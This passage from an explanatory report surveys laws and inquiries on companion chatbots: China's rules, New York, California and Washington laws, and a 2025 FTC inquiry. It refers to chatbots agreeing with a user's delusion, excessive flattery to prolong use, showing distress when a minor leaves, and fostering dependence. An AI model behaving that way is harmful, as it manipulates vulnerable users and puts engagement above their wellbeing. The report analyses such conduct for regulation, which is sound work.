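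| China's draft rules of December 2025 | Human takeover in a suicidal crisis | No making dependence a design goal; easy exit; reminder after two hours |

Laws in New York and California mostly address how chatbots behave. The crisis protocols they require cover suicide and self-harm, so they would not help a user whose chatbot agrees that her colleagues are spying on her. The reminders the laws require may also never appear if a company resets the timer with every new chat.

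California came close to regulating the incentive to maximize engagement. An earlier version of SB 243 would have required companies to take steps to stop companion chatbots from offering unpredictable rewards or otherwise encouraging more use, but legislators removed that requirement. They also passed a separate bill, AB 1064, that would have kept minors from using companion chatbots that could foreseeably prioritize validation over accuracy or the child's safety, or engagement over required safeguards. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, arguing that it could amount to a ban on minors using such tools. His concern was reasonable, because almost any chatbot can foreseeably validate something it shouldn't.

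Washington's law is narrower and easier to apply. It bans excessive praise intended to prolong use, prompts to return for emotional support, and displays of distress when a minor wants to leave. Investigators can test for displays of distress by saying goodbye to the chatbot, as De Freitas and colleagues did. But because the ban concerns what the chatbot does in conversation, it would be much harder to use against a company that compared four versions that all avoided these behaviors and released the one with the best retention.

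China's rules on humanlike chatbots took effect in July 2026. The draft's ban on making dependence a design goal comes closest to addressing how companies develop a model, but a company can produce dependence without intending to. OpenAI would deny that it ever wanted users to depend on GPT-4o, and that might be true. Requiring companies to measure inappropriate agreement before each release, and to record why they chose that version, would avoid the argument about intentions.

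### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, began an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm before and after release. The orders therefore cover both explanations of safety drift.

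The FTC used a power that lets it demand information for a study without accusing a company of breaking the law. It could use this power to obtain the retention data missing from the public complaints. But the law limits what confidential business information it can publish, so the public may see only general findings and not individual companies' numbers.
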